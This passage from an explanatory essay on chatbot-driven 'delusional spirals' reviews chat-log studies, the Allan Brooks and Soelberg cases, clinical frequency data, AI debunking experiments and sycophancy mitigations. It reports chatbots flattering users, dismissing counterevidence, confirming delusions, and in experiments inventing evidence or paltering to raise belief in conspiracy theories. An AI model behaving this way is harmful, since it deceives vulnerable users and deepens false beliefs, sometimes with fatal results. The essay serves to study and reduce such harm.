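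The model could also have missed real cases, because it was given only three earlier messages and might not recognise an excuse for something the user had brought up an hour before. The 2.7% is also a share of all messages. A more useful figure would be the share of occasions on which counterevidence came up, and that may be large. In Stanford Report's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’*, Jared Moore lists dismissing counterevidence among the things chatbots often do. Individual cases in the logs support his claim better than the count does.

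One participant, discussing whether AI is conscious, showed the chatbot contrary articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the participant that they were in "danger" for having discovered something that others had worked hard to suppress. As in Dana's case, the theory itself included a reason to ignore critics.

*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes press reports about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who suspected that he was under surveillance. When he switched off a printer that he shared with his mother, she became angry, and ChatGPT reportedly told him that her reaction fitted "someone protecting a surveillance asset". This reply turned an ordinary quarrel into evidence of surveillance and gave him a reason to distrust the person best placed to question his belief. Soelberg later killed his mother and himself.

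### How far the figures can be trusted

The preprint on the 19 logs gives two figures for sycophancy. Its introduction reports markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, but the caption of the chart it cites gives more than 70%. The summary that Moore and colleagues provide with the citation of the published version gives only the lower figure, so that one is safer to use. That figure also covers more than flattery, since one of the six codes behind it is for restating what the user said, which a good listener does too.

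The participants came forward because they had been harmed, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Without a comparison group of ordinary users, we don't know whether chatbots praise everyone in 65% of messages. If they do, praise alone could hardly explain why these 19 people came to harm. One log also accounts for 31% of all the messages, though averaging by participant reduces its influence.

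Overall agreement between the model and the human raters was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, scoring 0.61 on a similar measure, so the disagreement is partly because the codes call for judgement.

About 81% of the messages whose model is known came from GPT-4o, the model whose sycophantic update OpenAI withdrew, and 12% came from GPT-5. Moore and colleagues had too little data to compare the two, but GPT-5 still showed sycophancy. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of both models, one research assistant who graded the conversations wrote that GPT-5 "de-escalated the user's more delusional impulses", and another wrote that it had redirected a user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. The logs are therefore better evidence of what went wrong in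 2024 and 2025 than of how current models behave.

### Allan Brooks's reality checks

The case of Allan Brooks shows how a belief can survive repeated attempts to test it. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times* obtained the full transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT and told his story in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025). Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT about the number pi after watching a video with his son. Over the next three weeks he spent about 300 hours talking to it and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet.

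Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his findings were real, and each time it reassured him. He also wrote to experts and government agencies to warn them, and almost nobody answered. Their silence was a reason for doubt, since people would probably reply to a credible warning about the internet's security. But ChatGPT told him that they were not responding because his findings were so serious.

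Eventually he described the discovery to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he used at work. It replied that the chance the discovery was true was close to zero, and he soon stopped believing in it.

Brooks's 50 checks failed for the same reason that Dana's three agreements do. ChatGPT would apparently have reassured him whether or not the mathematics was sound, so asking again could not help. Gemini was useful mainly because it had taken no part in the conversation. When Hill and Freedman had Gemini and a Claude model continue Brooks's conversation from various points, both responded much as ChatGPT had. This fits Luthra's later finding that models drift back to affirming delusions during a conversation.

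Unlike the closed-minded believer in the philosophers' examples, Brooks kept looking for evidence that he was wrong, and one clear answer from another source was enough to change his mind. Most of the excuses for dismissing contrary evidence came from ChatGPT, and his belief withstood that evidence only as long as he relied on ChatGPT to interpret it.

### Three accounts of the spiral

Researchers disagree about how to describe such exchanges between a user and a chatbot. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe a process they call bidirectional belief amplification. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot's reply strengthens it, and the user's stronger wording then shapes the next reply. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce.

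*Technological folie à deux* simulated 300 conversations of ten turns each, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. In each one, the user began by noticing that colleagues had not invited them to lunch and wondering whether this was deliberate. The researchers varied how paranoid the user was and gave the chatbot one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other.

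The first half of that result is more informative because it shows how a real chatbot model responds to a suspicious message. The second half shows how a language model behaves when told to act like a paranoid person, and Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that this provides little evidence about human minds. They also had to instruct some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, assuming that long conversations can produce such behaviour.

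The philosopher Lucy Osler doubts that we should always treat the user and the chatbot as two separate parties. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can take place partly in the tools we use, as when someone relies on a notebook to remember things. Because people now use chatbots to remember, reason and tell the story of their own lives, Osler argues that a delusion can form in the joint activity, so that a person hallucinates *with* the chatbot. Unlike a notebook, a chatbot is both a tool for thinking and something like another person who confirms the result, a combination she considers especially seductive. One of her examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a companion chatbot had encouraged his idea of himself as an assassin.

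Osler's account fits Brooks better than the two-party picture, because Brooks lacked the mathematics to defend his discovery alone. Researchers could check whether it fits other users by asking them to justify their beliefs without the chatbot. Users should struggle if the reasoning took place largely in the conversation, but so would those who had merely trusted a persuasive partner. The test therefore might not distinguish the two accounts, which may be descriptions of the same events.

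Augustin and colleagues describe three chatbot tendencies that combine in an "amplification spiral", a term they take from people who have been through one. The chatbot picks up the user's wording and style, generates content fitted to the user's history and ideas, and validates those ideas without testing them against reality. They illustrate the second tendency with Soelberg, who asked ChatGPT to examine a receipt for Chinese food. It reportedly found references in it to his mother, a former girlfriend and intelligence agencies. Unlike a book about surveillance, which could also have fed his suspicions, the chatbot could connect them to people in his life.

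They also point out that a friend would eventually get tired or annoyed, whereas a chatbot can go on indefinitely. Their example is evidently Brooks's case.

The evidence is better for the separate parts of Augustin and colleagues' framework than for the combination. They cite a study of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o in which the model strongly adapted its language to the user's first message, while users gradually shifted towards the model's. Nobody has shown that this mirroring makes delusions more likely. Augustin and colleagues call the framework a hypothesis. They count the 19 logs as support for it, but those logs mainly show that sycophancy was common. An experiment could test the framework by switching off one tendency at a time. If validation alone caused most of the harm, the other two tendencies would matter less than they suppose.

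### How often it happens

The most quoted figure for frequency comes from OpenAI, which estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Some people have psychosis or mania at any given time, and many of them presumably use ChatGPT, so the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them.

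Clinics report far fewer cases. According to Harvard Gazette's *what to make of ai psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. Olsen and colleagues, cited by Moore and colleagues, reviewed psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health.

The 61% figure that Dolan reported comes from a study by Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. They searched the centre's records for words such as "ChatGPT", and three raters read the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 28 of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026 had psychosis linked to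 chatbot use, or about one in 7,700.

That is probably an undercount, because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had written about AI. The patient total also includes people treated for any mental health problem, so the rate among people with psychosis must be higher. Someone like Brooks, who had no psychiatric history and recovered by asking another chatbot, might never appear in such records. The study is good evidence that these cases are rare in psychiatric care, but much weaker evidence of how many people hold a false belief with a chatbot's help and never see a psychiatrist.

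Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. This comparison alone proves little, since people in a first episode tend to be younger and may use chatbots more. The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* also describes 17 patients with psychosis whose dealings with AI were neutral. First episodes were less common among them than in the first group, which makes the difference more convincing, although the groups are small.

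Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people whose psychosis is just beginning find it confusing and are "hungry for answers". If so, they are looking for an explanation, and a chatbot will readily agree with the first one they suggest.

### What remains unsettled about cause

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and Torous distinguish four roles that a chatbot can play in psychosis. It may be a catalyst that brings on new symptoms, an amplifier that worsens existing ones, a co-author of a harmful story, or the object of a delusion. The Vanderbilt raters classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 64% of cases, as the object in 21%, and rarely as a catalyst.

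These are judgements from clinical notes, made with a rating system that nobody has validated clinically. They are also hard to make for a first episode, because early symptoms often go unnoticed until later. A patient who seems to have been well before using a chatbot may already have been falling ill, in which case the chatbot would have amplified the illness rather than caused it. Augustin and colleagues add that previously healthy people may form false beliefs through ordinary confirmation bias and social influence, so the two groups may need different explanations.

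The timing at Vanderbilt is suggestive but weak evidence. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. But that period makes up more than half of the study, so about 16 cases would have occurred then at a constant rate. Chatbot use was also growing, and clinicians probably asked about it more often after the press reported such cases.

A single patient can sometimes provide better evidence if the symptoms return when the patient is exposed to the suspected cause again. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a patient with new-onset psychosis who relapsed after going back to the chatbot. But she had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which could have caused a relapse by itself.

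Cause and effect may also be reversed, because people who are becoming unwell may talk to a chatbot for longer, and longer conversations tend to contain more affirmation. In the 19 logs, conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours anyway may have been more inclined to romance. Mehta and colleagues found evidence that users and chatbots influence each other, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Their study also had many of the same researchers and the same number of participants, so it may not be independent.

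Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions in a group of people, but companies often give a new version of a model to some users before the rest, which creates the comparison group that the chat-log studies lack. If signs of delusional thinking increased only among users who received a more agreeable version, that would be much stronger evidence that agreement was a cause. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harm and of borderline cases with independent researchers. Those records would be more useful if they also showed which version each user had.

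## What gets people to revise entrenched beliefs

Since 2024 several teams have tried using AI models to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Therapists have worked for much longer with patients whose beliefs hardly respond to evidence, and psychologists have tested simple instructions people can follow on their own.

### Answering the believer's own evidence

People who believe a conspiracy theory often know more about it than whoever is arguing with them, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence. A general rebuttal can easily miss the points that convinced a particular person. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that this was why earlier corrections had mostly failed. An AI model might do better because it can draw on many facts and fit its answer to what each person says.

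In the first experiment, American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a sentence, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only those who rated it above the midpoint. They randomly assigned 60% of these participants to three rounds of conversation with the model, which had seen their reasons and rating and argued against the theory. The rest talked to the model about an unrelated topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

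Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the control group. Relative to its starting level, belief fell by 21% in the first group and 1% in the control group. A second experiment, which used different wording and blocked participants from pasting in text, found a difference of 12.3 points. The researchers questioned the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

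Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, though less firmly. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed it fell below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The conversations reduced belief less among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. Their belief fell 5.8 points more than the control group's, with a confidence interval that reached almost to zero.

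These figures come from the original analysis, which contained mistakes. *Science*, which published it, issued an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern* that the researchers had not applied their screening rules as the article described, and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the fall in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The main finding therefore looks safe, although the exact numbers may shift a little.

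### Facts, tailoring and tone

A control group that discussed something irrelevant can't show which part of the conversation changed people's minds, so Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2025), in *Just the facts*, varied features of the conversation across eight groups with 1,297 people in total. The effect persisted under most of the changes. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that the method still worked when the researchers told the model to skip building rapport and just present facts.

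The evidence is less clear on how much it helps to tailor information to a person's own claim. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. One version of the model tailored its information to the participant's claim, and another also appealed to the participant's values. Both worked better than just stating that the claim was wrong, and neither was clearly better than the other. Appeals to values therefore seem unnecessary, but because both versions were tailored to the participant's claim, comparing them doesn't show how much the tailoring helped.

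*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 American adults in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Conversations with a model reduced conspiracy beliefs about the shooting more than a fixed fact sheet did. This suggests that answering people individually helps, though a conversation also takes more time and attention than a fact sheet. Encouragingly, the conversations worked even so soon after the event, when few established facts were available.

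Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report that the dialogues reduced belief in theories that are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice. But Costello, Pennycook and Rand took part in much of this research, so Nyhan's independent experiments are more informative than another success from the same group would be.

### Whether it matters who is speaking

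In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy belief or another belief they held that most experts reject. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an expert, to test whether people give way more easily to a machine because admitting a mistake to it is less embarrassing. Neither the label nor a more human-sounding style made a significant difference.

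In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result with 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. Confidence in a conspiracy theory about the pandemic fell by 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13 among those who believed they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, although the same model wrote the messages to both groups under the same instructions. The second group also considered their partner more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the difference.

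The gap between the human-label and AI-label groups may be smaller than it looks. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human, leaving about 180. They applied no such filter to the AI group, so the people left in the human-label group may have been unusually trusting. If the 87 had stayed in and not changed their minds at all, the average fall in belief would have been about 9 points, close to the AI group's 7. Ballot and colleagues found no differences in age, education or initial belief, but they did not measure how trusting people were. Boissin and colleagues found no effect of the label whether or not they excluded the doubters.

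It matters whether people think the speaker is fair. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment from October 2026, researchers led some people to see a chatbot as politically biased. Those people found it about 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. If Dana thought an assistant was on her employer's side, it would probably fail to persuade her, however good its facts were.

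### The same method in the other direction

Costello and colleagues' 2026 experiments tested whether invented facts can change minds as real ones do, using participants who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safety training, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o argued for the theories just as readily and almost as effectively, raising belief by 11.9 points. It lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against them.

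One participant wondered whether the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o made up evidence for this in a conversation, the participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49% to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Such corrections worked for most people. In the first experiment, they lowered belief by 19 points on average, to about 6 points below where it had started. However, the corrections came straight after the misleading conversation, before participants had time to repeat the theory to friends or build other beliefs on it.

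These results limit what the 2024 experiments can show about rationality. The experiments support the particularists' view that many believers respond to arguments, but people who respond about equally to true and invented evidence are not distinguishing true claims from false ones. Participants had no way to check the model's claims during the conversation.

Telling the model to use only accurate claims helped a good deal. Arguing for a theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations, often arguing against it instead as it set out the facts. In the rest, it was still 64% as effective as the model that was allowed to lie. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. Their study found it in real conversations,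 while Chandra and colleagues' simulated assistant misled people in much the same way by selecting true facts.

In the last experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models, which the researchers allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14, because in most conversations it disregarded the instruction to argue for the theory and argued against it. The models differed mainly in whether they followed this instruction, so developers can evidently choose whether their models will.

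Two results suggest that the truth has some advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. In the last experiment, participants also drafted social media posts about the theory. Hearing the case against it reduced the share who would publicly post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points, which was not statistically significant. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately believe.

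All these participants started out unsure, which made the two directions comparable. But it also means the experiments don't show how far a model could entrench someone like Dana, who is already at 90%.

### Belief traps

Someone who is strongly committed may need more than one conversation. Scheffer, Borsboom and colleagues (2022), in *Belief traps*, explain why with a simple model of confirmation bias. The evidence a person perceives affects their belief, and their belief in turn colours the evidence they perceive. Scheffer and colleagues draw this as a pair of curves, but one can also write it as an equation:

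B = tanh(s × (E + cB))

B is the strength of the belief, from −1 for firm disbelief to 1 for firm belief. E is the objective evidence, which is negative when it counts against the belief. The term cB is the colouring, so E + cB is the evidence as the person sees it. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, and s sets its steepness. A high s represents black-and-white thinking, in which a little evidence flips someone from complete disbelief to complete belief.

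If s × c is 1 or less, each amount of evidence leads to a single level of belief. If it is above 1, two people with the same evidence can settle at opposite ends of the belief scale. The table uses s = 2 and c = 1, chosen only for illustration.

| Objective evidence (E) | Where a believer settles | Where a disbeliever settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| −0.1 | 0.93 | −0.97 |
| −0.2 | 0.87 | −0.98 |
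| −0.3 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

The first pieces of counterevidence hardly affect the believer. Evidence of −0.2 looks to the believer like −0.2 + 0.87, or +0.67, so it still seems to support the belief, much as the clean audit did to Dana. The belief collapses suddenly when the evidence reaches about −0.27. Restoring it would then take evidence of about +0.27, because the former believer now sees weaker support as evidence against it.

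Counterevidence therefore achieves little if it stops short of the tipping point or the believer forgets it. Evidence that keeps accumulating may seem to achieve nothing for a long time and then change the belief all at once. In the model, another way out is to make the trap shallower. If s were 1 instead of 2, someone with no evidence either way would settle at 0. Scheffer and colleagues think that people can weaken both the bias and black-and-white thinking by deliberately overriding their first reaction, and that stress makes black-and-white thinking worse.

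Nobody has measured s and c in real believers, and some of the support for the theory is poor. Scheffer and colleagues cited *When Prophecy Fails* as an influential case study three years before Kelly showed how unreliable it is. The 2024 experiments also fit the model only loosely, because a brief push against a trapped belief should wear off, but the average fall in belief lasted two months. Perhaps people remembered the facts they had learned, which would be a lasting change in E. Or perhaps most were never deeply trapped and had not heard a good answer to their evidence before.

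### What therapists do with fixed beliefs

Scheffer and colleagues give cognitive behavioural therapy as an example of an organised way to override such reactions. The therapist and patient examine how the patient's thoughts, feelings and actions affect one another. Therapists have adapted it for psychosis, usually alongside medication. It normally runs for months, and the therapist avoids arguing with the patient about whether the belief is true.

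In the other version of Dana's story, repeated red lights on her way to work convinced her that her employer was watching her. A therapist would begin with open questions, such as when she first noticed the lights, what else was happening in her life then, and what she does when they turn red. Her answers would help the therapist understand how the belief arose and what keeps it going, and Dana would be more likely to trust someone who wants to understand her.

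Next, the therapist might ask her how convinced she is, from 0 to 100. A rating lets her move from 95 to 85 without admitting that she was wrong, helps them both notice small changes, and works against black-and-white thinking. They then list and rate other possible explanations, such as that the lights run on timers, or that she notices the red ones more because they make her wait.

Finally, Dana and the therapist agree on a test, often called a behavioural experiment. Dana might record every light for two weeks, including some on routes she picks by rolling a die. Before starting, she writes down what she expects if somebody controls the lights, what she expects if they run on timers, and how each result should change her rating. This last step matters most for a self-sealing framework. Once she has agreed that an ordinary mixture of red and green would count against her belief, she will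 find it harder to decide afterwards that the watchers let some lights turn green to fool her. She can still say so, but she and the therapist can then both see that she has added a new claim.

In trials, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) has a modest average effect on delusions. *What Constitutes Sufficient Evidence for Case Formulation–Driven CBT for Psychosis?* (Turner, Burger and colleagues, 2020) found an effect of roughly a third of a standard deviation, which means the average treated patient does better than about 63% of untreated ones. An earlier meta-analysis, *Cognitive-behavioural therapy for the symptoms of schizophrenia* (Jauhar, McKenna and colleagues, 2014), found an effect of 0.25 standard deviations on hallucinations and delusions combined, but only 0.08 in trials whose assessors did not know which patients had received the therapy. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore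 have come from assessors who expected to see it.

Therapy aimed at one kind of delusion may do better. Freeman, Emsley and colleagues (2021) tested a programme called Feeling Safe on 130 patients with persistent persecutory delusions, comparing it with the same amount of friendly conversation with a therapist. The programme focuses more on helping patients learn to feel safe than on disproving the threat. Patients go into situations they fear without their usual precautions, and get help with problems such as worry and poor sleep. By the end, their conviction in the delusion was about 11 points lower on a 100-point scale than the comparison group's. The standardised effect of 0.86 was large, partly because everyone had begun with high conviction and their scores varied little.

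The difference between these 11 points and the 16.8 that Costello and colleagues got in under ten minutes doesn't show that chatbots are better than therapists. Costello's participants were volunteers in online surveys, many of whom held beliefs about public events such as President Kennedy's assassination. Freeman's patients believed that somebody was trying to harm *them*, and still believed it despite treatment. The comparison groups differed too. Friendly conversation with a therapist may itself help, while chatting with an AI about an irrelevant topic did almost nothing.

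None of the AI experiments described here was designed to test people in acute psychosis, and a model that gives one rebuttal after another might frighten such a person or become part of the delusion. The therapy trials are equally poor evidence about ordinary conspiracy believers. They are also weak evidence about people at the height of an episode, because most of the patients were well enough to consent and attend regular sessions.

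### Considering the opposite

A much easier method is to ask people to imagine that the evidence had supported the opposite conclusion. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated the 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies and each became more convinced. They asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made no difference. They asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the study's methods the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and those participants did not become more extreme.

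The first instruction probably failed because people already thought they were being fair. The second gave them something specific to do. Dana could use the second by asking herself whether she would have called the auditors careless if they had reported finding spyware. If not, she is objecting to their result rather than their work, and she should trust them as much as she did before she read the report.

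The technique also works outside politics. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer mentioned a price for a used car that was too high or too low, then asked car experts to value the car. The experts' estimates shifted towards that price, but less so if they first had to say what might be wrong with it.

But asking for too many reasons can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found in *When Debiasing Backfires* that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more inclined to think its outcome had been inevitable. They apparently took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that few existed. Dana would do better to look for the one or two best innocent explanations for her manager's remarks than to list as many as she can.

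These experiments mostly involved students and professionals making judgements with little at stake, and measured the effect within a single session. They don't show whether the instruction would help someone who had believed for years that she was being watched, or whether she would remember to use it without being prompted.

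## How an assistant can test a belief against reality

An assistant could remind Dana to use techniques she might forget. The ways assistants strengthen false beliefs suggest what to remind her of. For example, if Dana tends to reinterpret results after seeing them, an assistant can ask her to say in advance what each possible result would mean. The table lists six such assistant behaviours. "Inferred" means that a behaviour follows from probability theory or psychology but has not been tested directly in an experiment with an assistant's users.

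| Behaviour | What it guards against | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what result would count against the belief before anyone looks | Reinterpreting the result afterwards | Inferred. Therapists do this, but as one part of a longer treatment |
| Give evidence that the user's hypothesis did not select | Examples that would look the same if the belief were false | Tested in a number puzzle, where it helped. Inferred for beliefs like Dana's |
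| Say what each rescue costs | Excuses that sound plausible one at a time | Inferred from Bayes' rule |
| Decline to count its own agreement as evidence | Counting one opinion several times | Inferred. In simulations, users who expected sycophancy spiralled less often |
| Point to a check outside the conversation | Relying on the assistant to interpret every result | Inferred, with some support from single cases such as Allan Brooks's |
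| Keep its assessment from turn to turn unless new evidence arrives | Drifting back into agreement | Tests show the drift but no reliable cure |

### A second audit for Dana

Suppose Dana returns to the assistant after the first clean audit. Her estimate of the probability that she is being monitored has fallen from 0.90 to 0.82, and she writes that the company obviously knows how to hide its software. The assistant can agree that auditors miss things and that her manager's remarks were odd. It can then ask what she would expect to see if nobody were reading her messages, and what finding would make her less sure that somebody is.

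Dana says she would believe the company's own records, because the first firm looked only at her devices. The assistant helps her turn this into a test. She could ask the company to let a firm of her choice examine the log of which administrators opened or exported messages from her account. If she works in Britain or the European Union, data protection law also generally entitles her to a copy of the personal data the company holds about her. The log is the stronger check, because a company with something to hide might leave things out of that copy.

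She asks the firm how well it does when clients test it. Suppose it detects 80% of the intrusions that clients stage and raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases where there was nothing to find. Her odds are now 4.5 to 1, so before the audit she and the assistant can work out what each result should do to them:

clean report: 4.5 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 1, a probability of 50%

report of monitoring: 4.5 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 36, a probability of 97%

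She writes both figures down. The assistant should do the same, because it also has to be ready to change its view if the auditors find something.

The report is clean. Dana now suspects that somebody warned the company, which then edited the log. This is possible, and the firm's record doesn't allow for it, since nobody warns the staged intruders. So the assistant asks what chance she would have given, before the audit, of somebody warning the company if there was monitoring. If she would have said 10%, the chance of a clean report despite monitoring was 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28, and her probability should now be 58%. If she would have said 50%, it should be 75%. The possibility of a warning therefore weakens the evidence from the clean report, but even at 50% she should be less confident than she was before the audit. She can also test her suspicion by asking who knew the audit date and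 whether the system records deletions.

Then Dana asks what the assistant thinks. It can give an estimate, but it should add that it knows only what she has told it, so asking again tomorrow will not give her a second opinion. Its doubts rest on the same information, so repeating them adds no new evidence either. If she comes back the next day with another vague remark from her manager, the assistant should start from its previous estimate and treat the remark as more weak evidence. But if the manager has quoted a private message word for word, the assistant should raise its estimate a lot.

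Some people don't want to put numbers on a fear, so the assistant could ask whether a clean audit report would make Dana much less sure, a little less sure or no less sure. If Dana answered "no less sure", they would both know that the audit was not worth requesting.

### Do instructions against agreement work?

Researchers have mostly tested a simpler approach than these six behaviours, telling a model not to agree so much. In 2026 de la Loza and Madisetti, of Georgia Tech, ran 1,280 simulated conversations with eight models in 16 scenarios. An instruction against excessive agreement reduced the models' confirmation of delusions by 73.8%. Adding self-reflection increased the reduction to 77%.

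The plain instruction removed about 74% of the original confirmation, and self-reflection removed only an eighth of what remained. The study involved no patients, so it shows a change in what models write, but not whether anyone would believe a delusion less as a result. A model can also confirm fewer delusions by changing the subject or declining to talk, and neither would help Dana find out whether she is right.

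Other studies also favour short, direct instructions. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) put 437 misleading questions to Claude Sonnet 4 and found that telling it to be truthful reduced sycophantic answers from 9.6% to 2.1%. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared an elaborate procedure for reasoning about the request with a brief instruction not to agree with false premises, flatter the user or validate unfounded beliefs. The brief instruction led to less sycophancy in seven of the eight versions of Gemini tested. The paper suggests that a long chain of reasoning gives a model more room to justify the agreeable answer.

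Asking a model to check itself seems to achieve less, because the tendencies that produced its reply also affect its review. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), prompting models to verify the answer or the question improved results by less than 4 percentage points, whereas a new training method improved them by 32 to 46. Self-reflection also had only a small benefit in the Georgia Tech test.

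The Associated Press (2026) describes a working paper by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that a chatbot is less sycophantic if it first converts the user's statement into a question. Users can also do this themselves. Dana could ask whether two such remarks from a manager are good evidence of monitoring. Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told the AP that models become more sycophantic as users become more emphatic.

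*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) used a gentle instruction to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing, and a firmer one that includes the line "Treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree." The firmer version also asks the model to point out missing evidence and stronger alternative explanations. This is close to reality testing, but the model still evaluates the claims entirely within the conversation. It is also unclear how long any such instruction keeps working, since the corrections Luthra tried mid-conversation wore off within a few turns.

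### What companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to flatter users or always agree with them, and says that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question. In October 2025 OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. Under this guidance, models should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas.

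Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on general principles of honesty than OpenAI's document, which is more specific about what to do when a user seems unwell. Under the constitution, Claude should express no more confidence than the evidence supports and should not create a false impression through selective emphasis, even if every statement is true. The second rule prohibits the truthful but sycophantic assistant that Chandra and colleagues simulated, which a ban on false statements alone would allow.

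Both documents are mainly about what a model may assert. An assistant could follow them by giving Dana a fair summary of her evidence, without asking what would change her mind or sending her to check a log. Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. The Model Spec already contained its rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

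Monitoring could catch some of the failures. *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that the researchers who studied the 19 chat logs want developers to measure how readily a model facilitates spirals and perhaps to add filters that flag dangerous conversations, though they accept that privacy could be an obstacle. The technology for such filters exists. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses Brooks's transcripts, which contain more than one million words, and reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag what ChatGPT wrote to him.

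### What the benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks now test models over many turns. In Paech's *Spiral-Bench*, a model called Kimi-K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced user who talks to the model under test. A third model looks for protective behaviours in the tested model's replies, which are pushback, de-escalation, redirection to safer topics and suggestions to seek help. It also looks for risky ones, such as praise, reinforcing delusions and claiming to be conscious.

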